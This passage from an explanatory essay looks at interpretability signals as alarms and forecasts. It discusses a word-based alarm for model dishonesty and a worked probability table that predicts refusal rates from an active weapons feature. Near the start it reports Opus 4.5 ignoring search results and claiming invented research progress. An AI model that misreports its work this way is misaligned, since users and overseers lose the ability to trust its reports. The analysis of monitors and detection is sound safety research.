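An alarm based on this word would activate in all three situations, but the word describes the model's own dishonesty only in the last one. The middle case is more complicated, because Opus 4.5 then ignored the search results and reported invented research progress. The last case is more encouraging than the results from *The Secret Agenda*, since the word appeared before the model had written anything about deception. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often the word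 would give a false alarm.

### Forecasting a refusal

The missing information can be written as part of a forecast. Suppose a weapons feature is active and $k$ stands for the kind of message, which includes who is speaking and what they want. Then

$$P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{active}) = \sum_k P(k \mid \text{active})\; P(\text{refusal} \mid k, \text{active})$$

The first factor in the sum depends on the users, and the second depends largely on how the developers trained the model. Suppose a model refuses 1% of questions for information about weapons and 95% of requests for help in making them. Two services use this model, and the feature is equally good at recognising the subject on both:

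| | School service | Service under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Share of activating messages that ask for information | 90% | 10% |
| Share that ask for help in making weapons | 10% | 90% |
| Refusals when the feature is active | 10.4% | 85.6% |
| Refusals if the model refused only 5% of requests for help | 1.4% | 4.6% |

The refusal rate measured on the school service would badly underestimate the rate on the other service. The bottom row has the same feature and messages but a model with weaker refusal training. This resembles the case where further training removed the refusals but barely changed the harmfulness scores.

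Training can also change what a model represents. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compared a model before and after its training as an assistant. After the training, the lens showed reactions such as safety concerns while the model was still reading the user's message. A link between activation and response measured before this training might not hold afterwards.

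In practice, it is hard to tell who is speaking, because the same sentence about making a weapon could be a user's request, a quotation in a document the user wants summarised, or part of the model's explanation of why it refused. Forecasting the response would therefore require measuring both the feature's value and which part of the conversation the model is treating as a request.

The refusal score that Zhao and colleagues measured on the last marker token would probably predict refusal better than any measure of the request's subject. By that token, though, the model has processed the whole request and is about to reply. The score can help a company stop an answer before it appears, but it is much less useful for predicting which future requests the model will refuse.

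Correctly predicting whether a model will refuse wouldn't show whether its answer is dangerous. Zhao and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it contained a standard phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot", and counted everything else as acceptance. Acceptance would therefore include both a reply that discusses a weapon's history without any usable details and one that gives real help. A reply can also begin by agreeing and turn into a warning a few sentences later, because the model continues to compute as it writes.
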